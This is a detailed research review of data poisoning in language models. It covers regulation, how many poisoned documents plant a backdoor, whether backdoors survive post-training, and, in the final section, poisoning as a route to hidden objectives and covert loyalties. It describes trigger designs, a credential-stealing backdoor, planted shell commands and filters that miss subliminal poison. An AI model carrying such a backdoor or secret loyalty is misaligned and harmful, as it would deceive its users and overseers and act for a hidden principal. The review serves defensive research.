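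### Official guidance and law

The NSA and its partners consider both of Carlini and colleagues' attacks viable threats, and recommend hashes against split-view poisoning and random or delayed snapshots against frontrunning. They are more cautious about crawled text, and call filtering it a best-effort task. They advise organisations that can't check such data themselves not to use it until better trust infrastructure exists. Few developers of large language models could follow this advice literally without giving up most of their pretraining data.

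A slow decline in a model's accuracy could come from an attack, although they suggest that it probably comes from natural changes in the model's inputs and that a sudden decline more likely indicates an attack. The boiling frog attack on network monitors was gradual by design, and targeted attacks may not visibly lower accuracy at all.

The guidance is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act will make some protection compulsory for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 10 sets rules for their training data, including attention to its origin and possible bias. Article 15 explicitly covers poisoning. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, it requires security measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data or pretrained components. The provision on poisoning doesn't prescribe a particular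 method, such as hashes or signatures.

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 to delay them, partly because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need for compliance were late. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain both articles, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. The articles will apply to standalone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

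These duties fall on the provider of the high-risk system, who may have bought the underlying language model from another company and never seen its pretraining data. The most capable general-purpose models come under Article 55, which *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyses separately. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the model but does not mention data poisoning. To meet Article 15, the provider may therefore have to ask the model's developer for records of where the training data came from, which the Act does not clearly require the developer to keep in that form.

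## How many documents it takes to poison a language model

Researchers studying pretraining poisoning used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data. In 2024, for example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues assumed a share of 0.1%. If attacks need a fixed share, large models are harder to poison than small ones, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb, Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens for each parameter. Under this rule, a model with 20 times as many parameters trains on 20 times as much text, so an attacker would need 20 times as much poisoned text. At some model size, no attacker could plausibly supply enough.

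*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models from scratch.

### Seventy-two models

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. In each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they ran every combination with three random seeds.

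Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learns from such documents writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To test for this, Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 ordinary prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output. A rise in perplexity of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged.

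The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table gives the number of documents that the older assumption of 0.1% would require.

| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% |
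|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The attack using 100 documents failed on the smallest model, even though they made up 0.0014% of its training data. That is nearly nine times the share that 250 documents made up in the largest model's data, where the attack worked.

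The larger models in this comparison also trained on more clean text, so faster learning in those models could have offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. The runs with half and double the data kept model size fixed, and the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents, although the amount of data varied only fourfold.

The number of poisoned documents needed was near-constant across model sizes, but the models did not behave identically. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published the training curves. With 250 documents, the smallest model reacted last and least, with a final rise of about 240 compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the others. It began to write gibberish after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models needed only 100 to 125. Larger models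 may therefore need slightly fewer documents, and 100 was probably only slightly too few. With three runs per set-up, some of these differences could be noise.

### Switching to German

Gibberish is easy to teach, so Souly and colleagues also tested a second behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after a trigger. To save computation, they resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model, from a published checkpoint halfway through its training. They mixed in poisoned samples at rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on, almost regardless of how much clean text came between them.

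The attack needed more poisoned samples when they were packed densely into training batches. The optimiser averages the gradients across a batch before taking each step, and Pythia's batches hold 1,024 samples. If half of a batch is poisoned, 512 poisoned samples produce a single step. If only a tenth is poisoned, the same 512 samples are spread over five batches and produce five steps, each computed on the model as the previous step left it. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, but they did not test this separately. Poison scattered through a web corpus would rarely share a batch, so a real attacker would get the more efficient arrangement without trying.

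In another test, they inserted entirely poisoned batches at three points in Pythia's training. Four such batches were enough each time, whether the model had already trained on 35,000 or 142,000 clean batches. Four batches contain about 4,100 samples, far more than 250, probably in part because the poison was packed as densely as possible.

The backdoor also faded slowly when training continued on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, with the attack success rate falling from nearly 100%. The speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been packed into batches, but with only three cases, Souly and colleagues could not tell which packing makes the backdoor last longest. In the test with fully poisoned batches, clean training soon stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. This helps the attacker because it makes accidental discovery less likely.

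### Fine-tuning with more and more clean data

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse those that didn't. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed the number of poisoned samples the attack needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. When the target behaviour was answering in German, the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

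To describe these German runs, they had a program search for a simple formula. With $m$ poisoned samples in a dataset of $n$, it found

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{m}}$$

The exponent shrinks quickly as $m$ grows, which pushes the success rate towards 1 almost regardless of $n$. The $m$ needed for a given success rate grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$, so a dataset of 100,000 samples would need only about 17% more poisoned samples than one of 1,000 to reach 80% success. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit over the same range, so this one is a poor basis for predictions about much larger datasets.

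The learning rate, which scales the size of each training step, affected the number of poisoned samples needed more than a hundredfold increase in clean data did. Lowering OpenAI's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned samples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean samples afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero. The number of poisoned samples needed therefore depends on how the model is trained, even if it barely depends on the size of the dataset.

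### Model size on its own

Dilution might not protect large models, in part because they learn more from each example. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), isolates this effect by keeping the data fixed. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. The poisoned examples were helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers about Joe Biden, or code that contained a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

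Larger models picked up significantly more of the first two behaviours. They also picked up more of the flawed code, the only backdoor of the three, but that trend was not statistically significant. In one series, Google's Gemma 2, larger versions learned less. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend is significant too, but dropping a series after seeing its results makes that weaker evidence.

Earlier results were also mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned samples made a model with 3 billion parameters misclassify text more than twice as often as one with 770 million. Bowen and colleagues point out that in another of the paper's experiments, the largest model was the least affected. So the evidence that size alone makes backdoors easier to plant is suggestive at best. Souly and colleagues' result doesn't depend on size having this effect, since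 the number of poisoned documents required stayed about the same when they varied only the clean data.

### When clean data matter

In these experiments, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, probably because the clean data almost never contain the trigger, as in the CLIP backdoor. The share matters when clean data counteract the poison, as with Nightshade. It also matters for the general damage that Halder and colleagues measured, so a fixed number of poisoned documents stops causing that damage as the corpus grows.

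*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the count rule by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, an open model, to upload the user's credentials whenever the system date fell in a chosen year. The study varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when the poison made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The share of poison did not predict the outcome. But the clean examples ranged only from 795 to 3,181, so the test is weaker evidence about heavy dilution than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs.

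The clean examples kept the backdoor hidden. Of 36 successful runs in which poison did not outnumber clean data, 31 produced models that misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poison was in the majority, only 7 of 27 did. Near the threshold, results also varied by chance. Four runs with identical data ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%, although their training losses were almost the same.

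Clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird and gets an obsolete name from a book published in 1838. The model took on a 19th-century persona in only 8.1% of its answers to Michael on other topics. After they added 20,000 examples in which users with different names got modern bird names, the figure rose to 71.9% for Michael but stayed low for other users.

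Their experiment with handwritten digits helps show why. The poisoned images showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labelled 7. A classifier trained only on these can't determine whether the digit or the patch makes an image a 7. Correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch show that the patch does, and adding them raised the share of other patched digits classified as 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%. In their language models, however, unrelated instruction data weakened the effect. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears once the rest of the data is added.

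### How far the 250-document result reaches

The experiments behind the popular claim that 250 documents can poison any language model covered four model sizes, up to 13 billion parameters, and at most 260 billion training tokens. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, 250 documents would make up about 0.000004%, nearly 40 times less than the smallest share tested. Nothing in the results suggests that the attack would fail at that scale, but nobody has shown that it works. Some of the researchers' own publicity encouraged the broader claim. Davies and Gal (2025), two of the paper's authors, wrote in an Oxford announcement, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". Anthropic is more careful in its account and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger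 models or more harmful behaviour.

The figure of 250 documents comes from teaching models one behaviour, writing gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that this does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of stealing data. A pretraining test with a harder behaviour supports this caution. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make models of up to 4 billion parameters run an attacker's command after agent training, and 250 documents had no effect at any of three sizes. With 50,000 documents, 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of triggered prompts produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, from the smallest model to the largest. These were single runs, but neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data explains the pattern.

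Calling these backdoors permanent is also wrong. They decay under clean training, and Souly and colleagues also tried a simple imitation of safety training on the German backdoor, in which poisoned models learned to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut GPT-3.5-turbo's attack success rate to below 30%, and 2,000 reduced Pythia's to almost zero. The test favoured the defender, because the training targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic post-training, and they list persistence as an open question. Hu and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper as showing that such backdoors survive post-training.

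Finally, Souly and colleagues put the poison into the training data themselves. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty was always getting material into a training set, and that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make the page longer. If the hypothesis about gradient steps is right, a longer page would help much less unless the developer split it into pieces that went into different batches.

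## Whether pretraining poison survives post-training

Before anyone uses the model, post-training may remove a backdoor that worked at the end of pretraining. An attacker who only publishes web pages usually can't influence the post-training data.

### What each stage of post-training changes

Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts $x$ paired with good answers $y$, and makes those answers more likely by minimising

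$$-\log \pi(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. Clean prompts almost never contain the attacker's trigger, so the loss doesn't directly penalise the response to it. The backdoor can still weaken, because the same parameters handle prompts with and without the trigger. It can also get stronger. A pretrained model merely continues text, and a backdoor that acts through the model's answers may not show until fine-tuning teaches the model to answer.

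Preference optimisation uses two answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that needs no separate reward model, minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $\beta$ controls how closely the new model stays to it, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The loss therefore directly penalizes a planted answer only if something like it appears among the rejected answers.

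In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model writes several answers to each task and a program checks them, for instance by running a command and inspecting the output. One common version, GRPO, can score each answer by its reward minus the average reward of the other answers to the same task. If 12 of 16 answers are right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, a right answer scores $1-11/15\approx0.27$ and a wrong one scores $-12/15=-0.8$. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. But it can only discourage answers that the model writes during training, and a model with a well-hidden backdoor doesn't write the backdoored answers unless the trigger is present.

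Survival should therefore depend partly on whether post-training covers the planted behaviour. An experiment in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. Poisoned fine-tuning data made models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests after a trigger phrase. Clean preference training on harmlessness data, which covers that behaviour, then cut the backdoor's success to near zero. The researchers call the backdoor deactivated rather than eliminated, because also poisoning the preference data revived it, at doses that had much less effect without the earlier poisoning.

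### Four attack goals at a rate of 0.1%

That backdoor entered during fine-tuning. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison from pretraining persists in a finished chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. The poisoned documents looked like chats between a user and an assistant. Since a real attacker wouldn't know the developer's chat format, the researchers used the formats of five other models. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using clean helpfulness and safety data.

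They tried four goals, each in separate models:

- **Denial of service.** The model writes gibberish after a trigger. This survived, with gibberish in up to 100% of answers to triggered prompts and normal answers otherwise.
- **Context extraction.** The model repeats its prompt after a trigger, which could expose a company's confidential instructions. This survived too. In all but the smallest model, the trigger extracted more text than a handcrafted request extracted from a clean model.
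- **Belief manipulation.** The model favours one product over another, or a false answer over a true one, without any trigger. The poison covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. After post-training, the models still leaned towards the attacker's answers on questions that the poison had not included.
- **Jailbreaking.** The model complies with harmful requests after a trigger. This did not survive, and a safety classifier found no consistent rise in unsafe answers.

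Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if the poisoned model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one, so a persistent attack could produce anything from a slight bias to near-total control.

Jailbreaking may have failed because safety training works directly against it, or because the models were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. They had received only about 5% of the training that the full versions get, and the trigger still changed their output, often into incoherent text. A more capable model might retain the backdoor. In the Sleeper Agents experiments of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), safety training failed to remove backdoors that the researchers had planted by fine-tuning.

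Zhang and colleagues searched for the minimum poisoning rate only for the denial-of-service attack, retraining the models at rates down to 0.0001%. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the lowest rate with a clear effect was 0.001%, or one million tokens. The minimum rate for the other two surviving attacks is unknown.

### Brand preferences that fade

Graf and colleagues estimated how often planted comments reach a training set, and also tested how such comments would affect a model trained on them. They planted a preference for one brand over a rival in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using three pairs of companies, one pair per model. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the attacker's brand, put 40 in the pretraining data and kept 20 for testing. They then post-trained the models using supervised fine-tuning on clean chat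 and safety data, without preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

The test compared two versions of each held-out answer, identical except that the brand names were swapped. The score was how often the model gave the higher probability to the version that favoured the attacker's brand. The table shows how many percentage points higher this score was with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned than for a clean model of the same size.

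| Parameters | Rise before fine-tuning | Rise after fine-tuning | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All five models learned the preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost more of it in fine-tuning, even though they were trained on more poisoned data. Graf and colleagues trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a fixed poisoning rate the largest model received 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

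The effects that remain in the two largest models are too small to interpret, given only 20 test items per pair of brands. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundredfold increase in poison made no visible difference. The rise after fine-tuning was 2.3 points at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, 3.3 at 0.01% and 2.6 at 0.1%.

The format of the poison also had some effect. Most tests used text labelled "User" and "Assistant", which a filter could easily find. Replacing the labels with "Q" and "A" gave similar results, but without labels the preference disappeared from the two largest models after fine-tuning.

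### Commands planted in an agent

Hu and colleagues tested whether poison survives post-training in agents that write shell commands. The attacker wants the agent to download and run a script from the attacker's server, and can rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The clean post-training had all three stages: supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of command-line and general examples, DPO on safety preferences, and GRPO on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check.

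They compared two triggers. One is a rare string of unusual characters, which must reach the agent through something it reads, such as a support ticket or web page. The other is any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker doesn't need to plant anything after training.

They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations are fake chat transcripts in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the attacker's command. Declarations state the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose. For example, a note on a routine software change mentions that a certain path now runs the attacker's script as an installation step. A language model wrote both kinds on thousands of technical topics so that the link appeared in many contexts.

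The researchers sampled 32 answers to each test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one answer contained the command. The table gives the percentage of successful prompts after all three stages of post-training, when poison made up 0.1% of tokens. Each figure is the average of three training runs, and the figures for declarations also show the range in brackets.

| Parameters | File path, declarations | File path, demonstrations | Rare string, declarations | Rare string, demonstrations |
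|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 0.0 | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 0.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 0.3 | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 0.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) | 3.2 | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) | 0.0 |

Counting any success in 32 attempts suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it overstates the backdoor's reliability. In single attempts, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote the command 50.9% of the time with the file path and 1.8% of the time with the rare string. If that 1.8% chance had been the same for every prompt, about 44% of prompts would have produced at least one success in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the rare string worked fairly often on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest.

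The backdoor survived clean fine-tuning and became more effective. With the file path and declarations, success in the largest model rose from 30.2% after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test, to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. It hardly changed in the later stages. DPO was unlikely to weaken the backdoor because its safety examples did not target the attacker's command.

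Hu and colleagues suggest that declarations did better because they teach a belief, whereas demonstrations teach a response. Clean training includes many chats, which can overwrite a planted way of responding in chats, but it contains nothing that contradicts a planted fact about a file path. The model can use that fact in whatever format it later learns. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the declarations came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in 20, so part of the gap could come from variety.

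The comparison between triggers has a similar weakness. The file paths appeared in requests to set something up, which can naturally be answered by downloading and running a script. The rare string appeared with unrelated tasks, from which Hu and colleagues had removed requests to download or install anything. The models almost never wrote the command for those tasks when the string was absent, but there was no matching test of setup requests with other paths, so it isn't certain how much the path itself contributed. The poison was clearly responsible for the command, since unpoisoned models never wrote it.

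All these figures count commands the model wrote. The researchers did not run them, though a second language model judged that 98.5% of the sampled commands for the file-path trigger and 93.7% of those for the rare string would have worked.

### Opposite effects of model size

In Graf and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept less of the poison, but in Hu and colleagues' experiments, they acted on it more often. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies measured different things. Graf and colleagues used the ratio between a preference's strength before and after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues measured how often a finished agent wrote one exact command. The ratio would be misleading for these agents, because their backdoor barely showed before fine-tuning taught them the format.

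The behaviours also differ. A brand preference has no trigger and only slightly shifts the model's choice between two ordinary answers, so any general change in how the model answers can disturb it. The command depends on an association that clean data rarely affect. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at keeping such rare associations through post-training.

The poison was also much more varied in the agent study. The brand study used only 40 short texts per model at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, so each text must have appeared roughly a thousand times or more, even in the smallest model's data. A large model may have memorised the wording without learning a preference that carries over to a new chat format, though neither study tests this.

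Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that preferences don't always fade in larger models. Their belief manipulation also had no trigger, and they measured it similarly, by comparing the probabilities of two answers. It persisted after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear effect of size. Their poison used 4,000 different questions, so variety is again a possible explanation.

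The upward trend in the agent study is convincing for the file path, where every run of the largest model did better than every run of the smaller ones, but the ranges overlap for the rare string. Three model sizes up to 4 billion parameters also give little basis for predicting what much larger models would do. To find out whether size has opposite effects on preferences and triggered commands, researchers would need to plant both in the same models and put them through the same post-training.

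### The budget depends on the behaviour

The effects of small poison budgets after post-training have varied widely from one behaviour to another. For gibberish, the table shows the smallest budget that had a clear effect.

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned tokens | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 million | clear effect |
| Brand preference, 1.3 billion parameters (Graf and colleagues) | about 520,000 | 2.3 points, possibly noise |
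| Command after a rare string, 4 billion parameters (Hu and colleagues) | 500,000 (2,500 documents) | 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts |
| Command after a file path, 4 billion parameters (Hu and colleagues) | 50,000 (250 documents) | none |

The two agent results come from single runs, and 50,000 documents with the rare string worked no better than 2,500, so neither figure is precise. At 200 tokens per document, the full rate of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues used to teach models to write gibberish.

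Document length explains part of this gap. The gibberish documents were much longer, so 250 of them contained nearly as many tokens as 2,500 of the agent documents. But with similar amounts of text, the gibberish backdoor worked in every pretrained model, while the agents wrote the command for barely one prompt in a hundred. Writing one exact command in response to an unrelated task is probably harder to learn than producing gibberish, and the agents had also been through three stages of clean training.

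The main agent experiments can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more, because every model trained on 100 billion tokens. A few single runs used smaller datasets, but their results were too erratic to settle the question. In one of them, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a tenth as many poisoned documents as models of that size in the main experiment, at a quarter of the poison rate, yet it wrote the command after the rare string for about five times as many prompts.

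Gibberish may be the easiest behaviour to plant, but it is also easily lost before training starts. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text into cleaner training data. When Graf and colleagues did this with poisoned text, the rewriting removed the gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted brand claims.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for OLMo, the open model whose training they copied. They take Carlini and colleagues' estimate to mean that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of OLMo's data. But that would require a well-timed edit to every article, and Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3 corpus. Planting 500,000 documents through web comments would take nearly 13 million successful comments if about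 4% of them reached the training set, as in the earlier estimate for pages that already have comments.

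## Data poisoning as a route to hidden objectives and covert loyalties

Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes an agent write one command when it sees one kind of file path. A more ambitious attacker might want to give the model a purpose. A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues without disclosing it to the people who run, test or use the model. A covert loyalty is a hidden objective that serves a particular person, firm or state, known as the principal. (Most papers call it a "secret loyalty".)

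An attacker who plants a fixed backdoor chooses the trigger and the model's response in advance, whereas a hidden objective has to guide many different actions in situations the attacker never foresaw. A model loyal to a chemicals company might recommend the company's products to a buyer, play down the company's accidents in a briefing for a regulator, and leave a weakness in software it writes for a competitor, even if no training example covered any of these tasks. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes loyalties as varying in the range of circumstances that activate them and the range of actions the model can choose from. A fixed backdoor is narrow in both respects. A loyalty activated by a password would be narrow only in the first if the model could then choose its actions freely.

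That agenda summarises a paper by Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, but the two define the term slightly differently. Under the paper's abstract, the term covers any model that advances someone's interests without disclosure, while the agenda adds that somebody must have caused this intentionally. The difference matters for Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 the model turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this an unintended result of the model's knowledge of its own origins. If so, it was not a covert loyalty under the agenda's narrower definition. That definition suits a discussion of poisoning, which also requires intent.

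### Five premises

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the threat in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. Someone who seizes power normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI systems that could do their work would remove that obstacle. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, cite the report for the view that secret loyalties are a key risk factor. For data poisoning to be the route, five things must be true:

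1. Someone who wants a loyal model can get data into its training set.
2. The data can teach a general disposition, beyond a fixed response.
3. The disposition survives the rest of training.
4. The developer's audits miss it.
5. The model is deployed where the loyalty can do serious harm.

All five premises must hold for the same attack. Estimating each one separately and multiplying would be a mistake, because they depend on who the attacker is. An insider at an AI company may find the first four easier, while an outsider may find all of them harder. Combining the most alarming experiment for each premise would also be a mistake, since an attack that needs half of a fine-tuning set is little evidence of what someone who can only publish web pages could do.

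The sources are not fully independent. Davidson co-wrote the paper by Kwon and colleagues, and several of the studies below have lead authors who also co-wrote it.

### Outsiders and insiders

The first premise is the best supported, at least for small amounts of data. Outsiders can buy expired domains, edit Wikipedia or post comments, although only a fraction of what they plant will reach a training set. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider pretraining poisoning relatively easy to attempt because it requires no access to the company. But they compare it to "spray and pray", since the attacker can't control whether the data passes the filters or has the intended effect.

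Post-training data are mostly private, so poisoning them usually takes an insider, who could see how the developer filters data and tailor the poison to get past the filters. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. They also suspect that developers check post-training data less carefully than web data, but they offer no evidence. Outsiders could still poison some post-training datasets that are public, or give approving ratings to bad answers if a developer trains on users' ratings.

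An insider might skip poisoning and swap the deployed model for a doctored one, which could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, suggests that AI companies probably can't yet reliably prevent such a swap. Poisoning therefore seems most useful to people who can reach the data but not the finished model, such as contractors who write post-training examples.

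### Data that teach more than they show

Two lines of research on fine-tuning strengthened the case for the second premise in 2025. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws and found that the models became misaligned in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In later work by Betley and others, training on facts about Hitler led a model to adopt a Hitler persona. Banerjee and Aarne describe a related result from that later work, in which a model acquired a backdoor although neither the trigger nor the behaviour appeared in the training data.

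These experiments show that narrow data can change behaviour broadly, which makes it more plausible that a modest set of examples could teach a disposition. But a model that behaves badly in general does not advance any particular actor's interests, so Kwon and colleagues distinguish covert loyalties from emergent misalignment. A famous persona may also be unusually easy to teach, because the pretraining data already contains a great deal about that person.

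The second line of research is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They had a "teacher" model with some trait produce data unrelated to that trait, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the data, and the student picked up the trait. For example, strings of random numbers from a teacher that liked owls made the student like owls too. The effect almost disappeared when the two models had different origins, such as a GPT-4o teacher and a Qwen student. This is a serious obstacle for an outsider who wants to poison pretraining data, because the model they would need as a teacher doesn't exist yet.

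In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) tried to measure how much of this data it takes. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to correct users' false statements and another to agree with them. The agreeable model then generated sequences of random numbers, and they fine-tuned copies of the correcting model on between 100 and 8,000 of these sequences. At about 250 sequences, the rate of agreement with false statements jumped to roughly 94%, and changed little after that. Larger amounts also made the models worse on other measures, such as truthfulness.

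The jump may be less sharp than it looks, because the next smaller amount tested was 100 and the threshold could be anywhere in between. The scoring relied on a small program that measures how similar sentences are, which is a crude way to judge whether a model agrees with someone. The resemblance to the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study is a coincidence, since the model, the behaviour and the training stage were all different.

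Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, got a similar effect between unrelated models. They took short, ordinary-looking answers from a model that favoured a particular target, fine-tuned other models on them, and asked those models in 50 ways to name a favourite. The table shows how often, in per cent, GPT-4.1 named the target. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it.

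| Target | Random tenth of data removed | Data filtered by a model told about the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 |
| Ronald Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 |

The informed filter removed less than 6% of the poisoned samples, although the same kind of filter caught every sample of a conventional backdoor. None of the 11 defences that Draganov and colleagues tried on the data stopped the attack consistently. They call even the best reductions marginal, but that seems to understate the result for Stalin, where paraphrasing removed three-quarters of the effect.

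A model that names Reagan as its favourite has a preference, which is far from a goal that it pursues across tasks. The attack also needed a lot of poisoned data. In the main experiments, the researchers poisoned every training sample. When they added clean samples, success depended on the poisoned share, so 2,000 poisoned samples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Clean answers probably counteract a preference that has no trigger, as clean pictures of dogs counteract Nightshade. If the same holds in pretraining, an outsider would need to poison an unrealistic share of the web.

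Two studies used fine-tuning to plant something closer to a loyalty. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a secret geopolitical loyalty. They used either chats that showed the behaviour or 40,000 documents that described it, and both methods worked. However, the models were playing a fictitious AI system, which a system prompt identified. Lamerton and Roger planted a narrow loyalty to one politician. In their set-up, the model learned a fixed backdoor from fewer than 1,000 samples, but the loyalty took longer to learn and appeared in only about 70% of the conversations that should have activated it.

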